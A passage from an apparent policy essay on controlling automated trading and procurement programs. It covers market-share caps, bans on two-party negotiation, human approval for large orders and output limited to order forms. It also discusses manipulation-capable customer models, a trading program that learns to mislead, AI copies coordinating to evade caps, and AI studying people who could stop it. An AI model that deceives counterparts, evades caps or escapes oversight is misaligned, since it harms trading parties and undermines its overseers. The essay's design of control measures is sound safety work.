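The percentages are changes in accuracy scores, not in profit, and Revolut did not publish the scores. Even so, a bank would have good reason to keep enlarging the network for loans, but little reason to do so for recurring payments. The largest version took about two weeks on 32 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip costs $3 an hour, that is about $32,000, so the computing cost would not deter a bank.

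Another of Revolut's tests is more worrying for mind-model safety. The network helped choose which message would bring back each person who had abandoned a loan application, and it scored 164 percent higher on this than the existing system. It is still a reduced-form model, because nothing in its design refers to anyone's goals or beliefs. But it predicts how a particular person will react to a particular message, which is much of what a manipulator needs to know. A rule that permitted "response functions" without limiting their size or inputs would allow this network.

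Other companies are building similar systems. *EventGPT* (2026) lists models from Nubank and Visa, and one that Starling Bank trained on 15 billion transactions and plans to deploy in 2027. A firm that starts with a demand curve could move towards such a model gradually, adding the customer's region, then past purchases, then the time of each visit. Each addition might improve its forecasts slightly, and none would look like a decision to start modelling customers' minds.

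The same commenter also doubted that the restriction would make an AI much safer. If an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is already badly wrong with it, and the fault will probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a good reason not to rely on the restriction to control a powerful general AI, whose goals might lead it to learn about the people who could stop it. It applies less to a narrow trading program, which could learn to mislead people without any hidden flaw because its owner may, in effect, be rewarding it for doing so.

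### Limiting what the system may do

An owner or regulator could instead limit the system's role and worry less about what it represents. The simplest limit is a cap on its market share. When the planner buys five million tonnes of steel, the last tonne adds 14 percent more to its bill than the tonne's price. At one million tonnes, the figure is about 3 percent, so the planner has much less to gain by holding back orders to keep the price down.

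If the rail network needs five million tonnes, five copies of the program could get around the cap by each buying one million. If they shared a goal, they would have the same power as one large buyer. The cap would therefore have to apply to the total purchases that any one owner or software provider controls. Software providers are included because shared software can weaken competition, as it did between Australia's batteries.

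A ban on two-party negotiation would keep the program out of the setting where a fitted curve has the least data and training rewards deception most. Officials would bargain with a lone mill themselves. The ban would have to define two-party negotiation carefully, because a market with six mills becomes one if five of them have no steel left to sell. It would also have to cover advice, or an official might read out whatever a language model suggested.

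Human approval could be required for orders outside the range of the data. If the planner fitted its curve to orders between three and seven million tonnes, it could order six million by itself but would need permission to order ten million. The official who decides can consider how mill owners will react to the news, which the program may not do. The official should also review orders of a familiar size when other conditions have changed, such as when a rival buyer has just announced a large project.

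The range must not widen automatically. If a program could exceed its largest past order by 5 percent each time and then refit its curve, it could double its limit in 15 orders without anyone's approval.

Requiring human approval for decisions outside the fitted range suits a planner that places a few large orders a year better than a shop that reprices 10,000 products every hour. If 1 percent of the shop's 240,000 daily decisions fell outside that range, and each took a minute to review, the shop would need five reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would probably start approving almost everything.

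Financial rules already combine automatic limits with human approval. According to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, investment firms must block unusually large orders and limit how many messages they send to a trading venue. After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, the system must shut down until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Limits on what the program may do should be more durable than limits on what it may model, because outsiders can check them. An exchange can see the size of an order, and a regulator can add up a buyer's purchases, without inspecting the program. If the owner secretly replaced the curve with a detailed model of every mill manager, a cap on purchases would still limit how far the program could move the price. The program could do more harm if it could also write to the managers, so it should probably be able to send only order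 forms.
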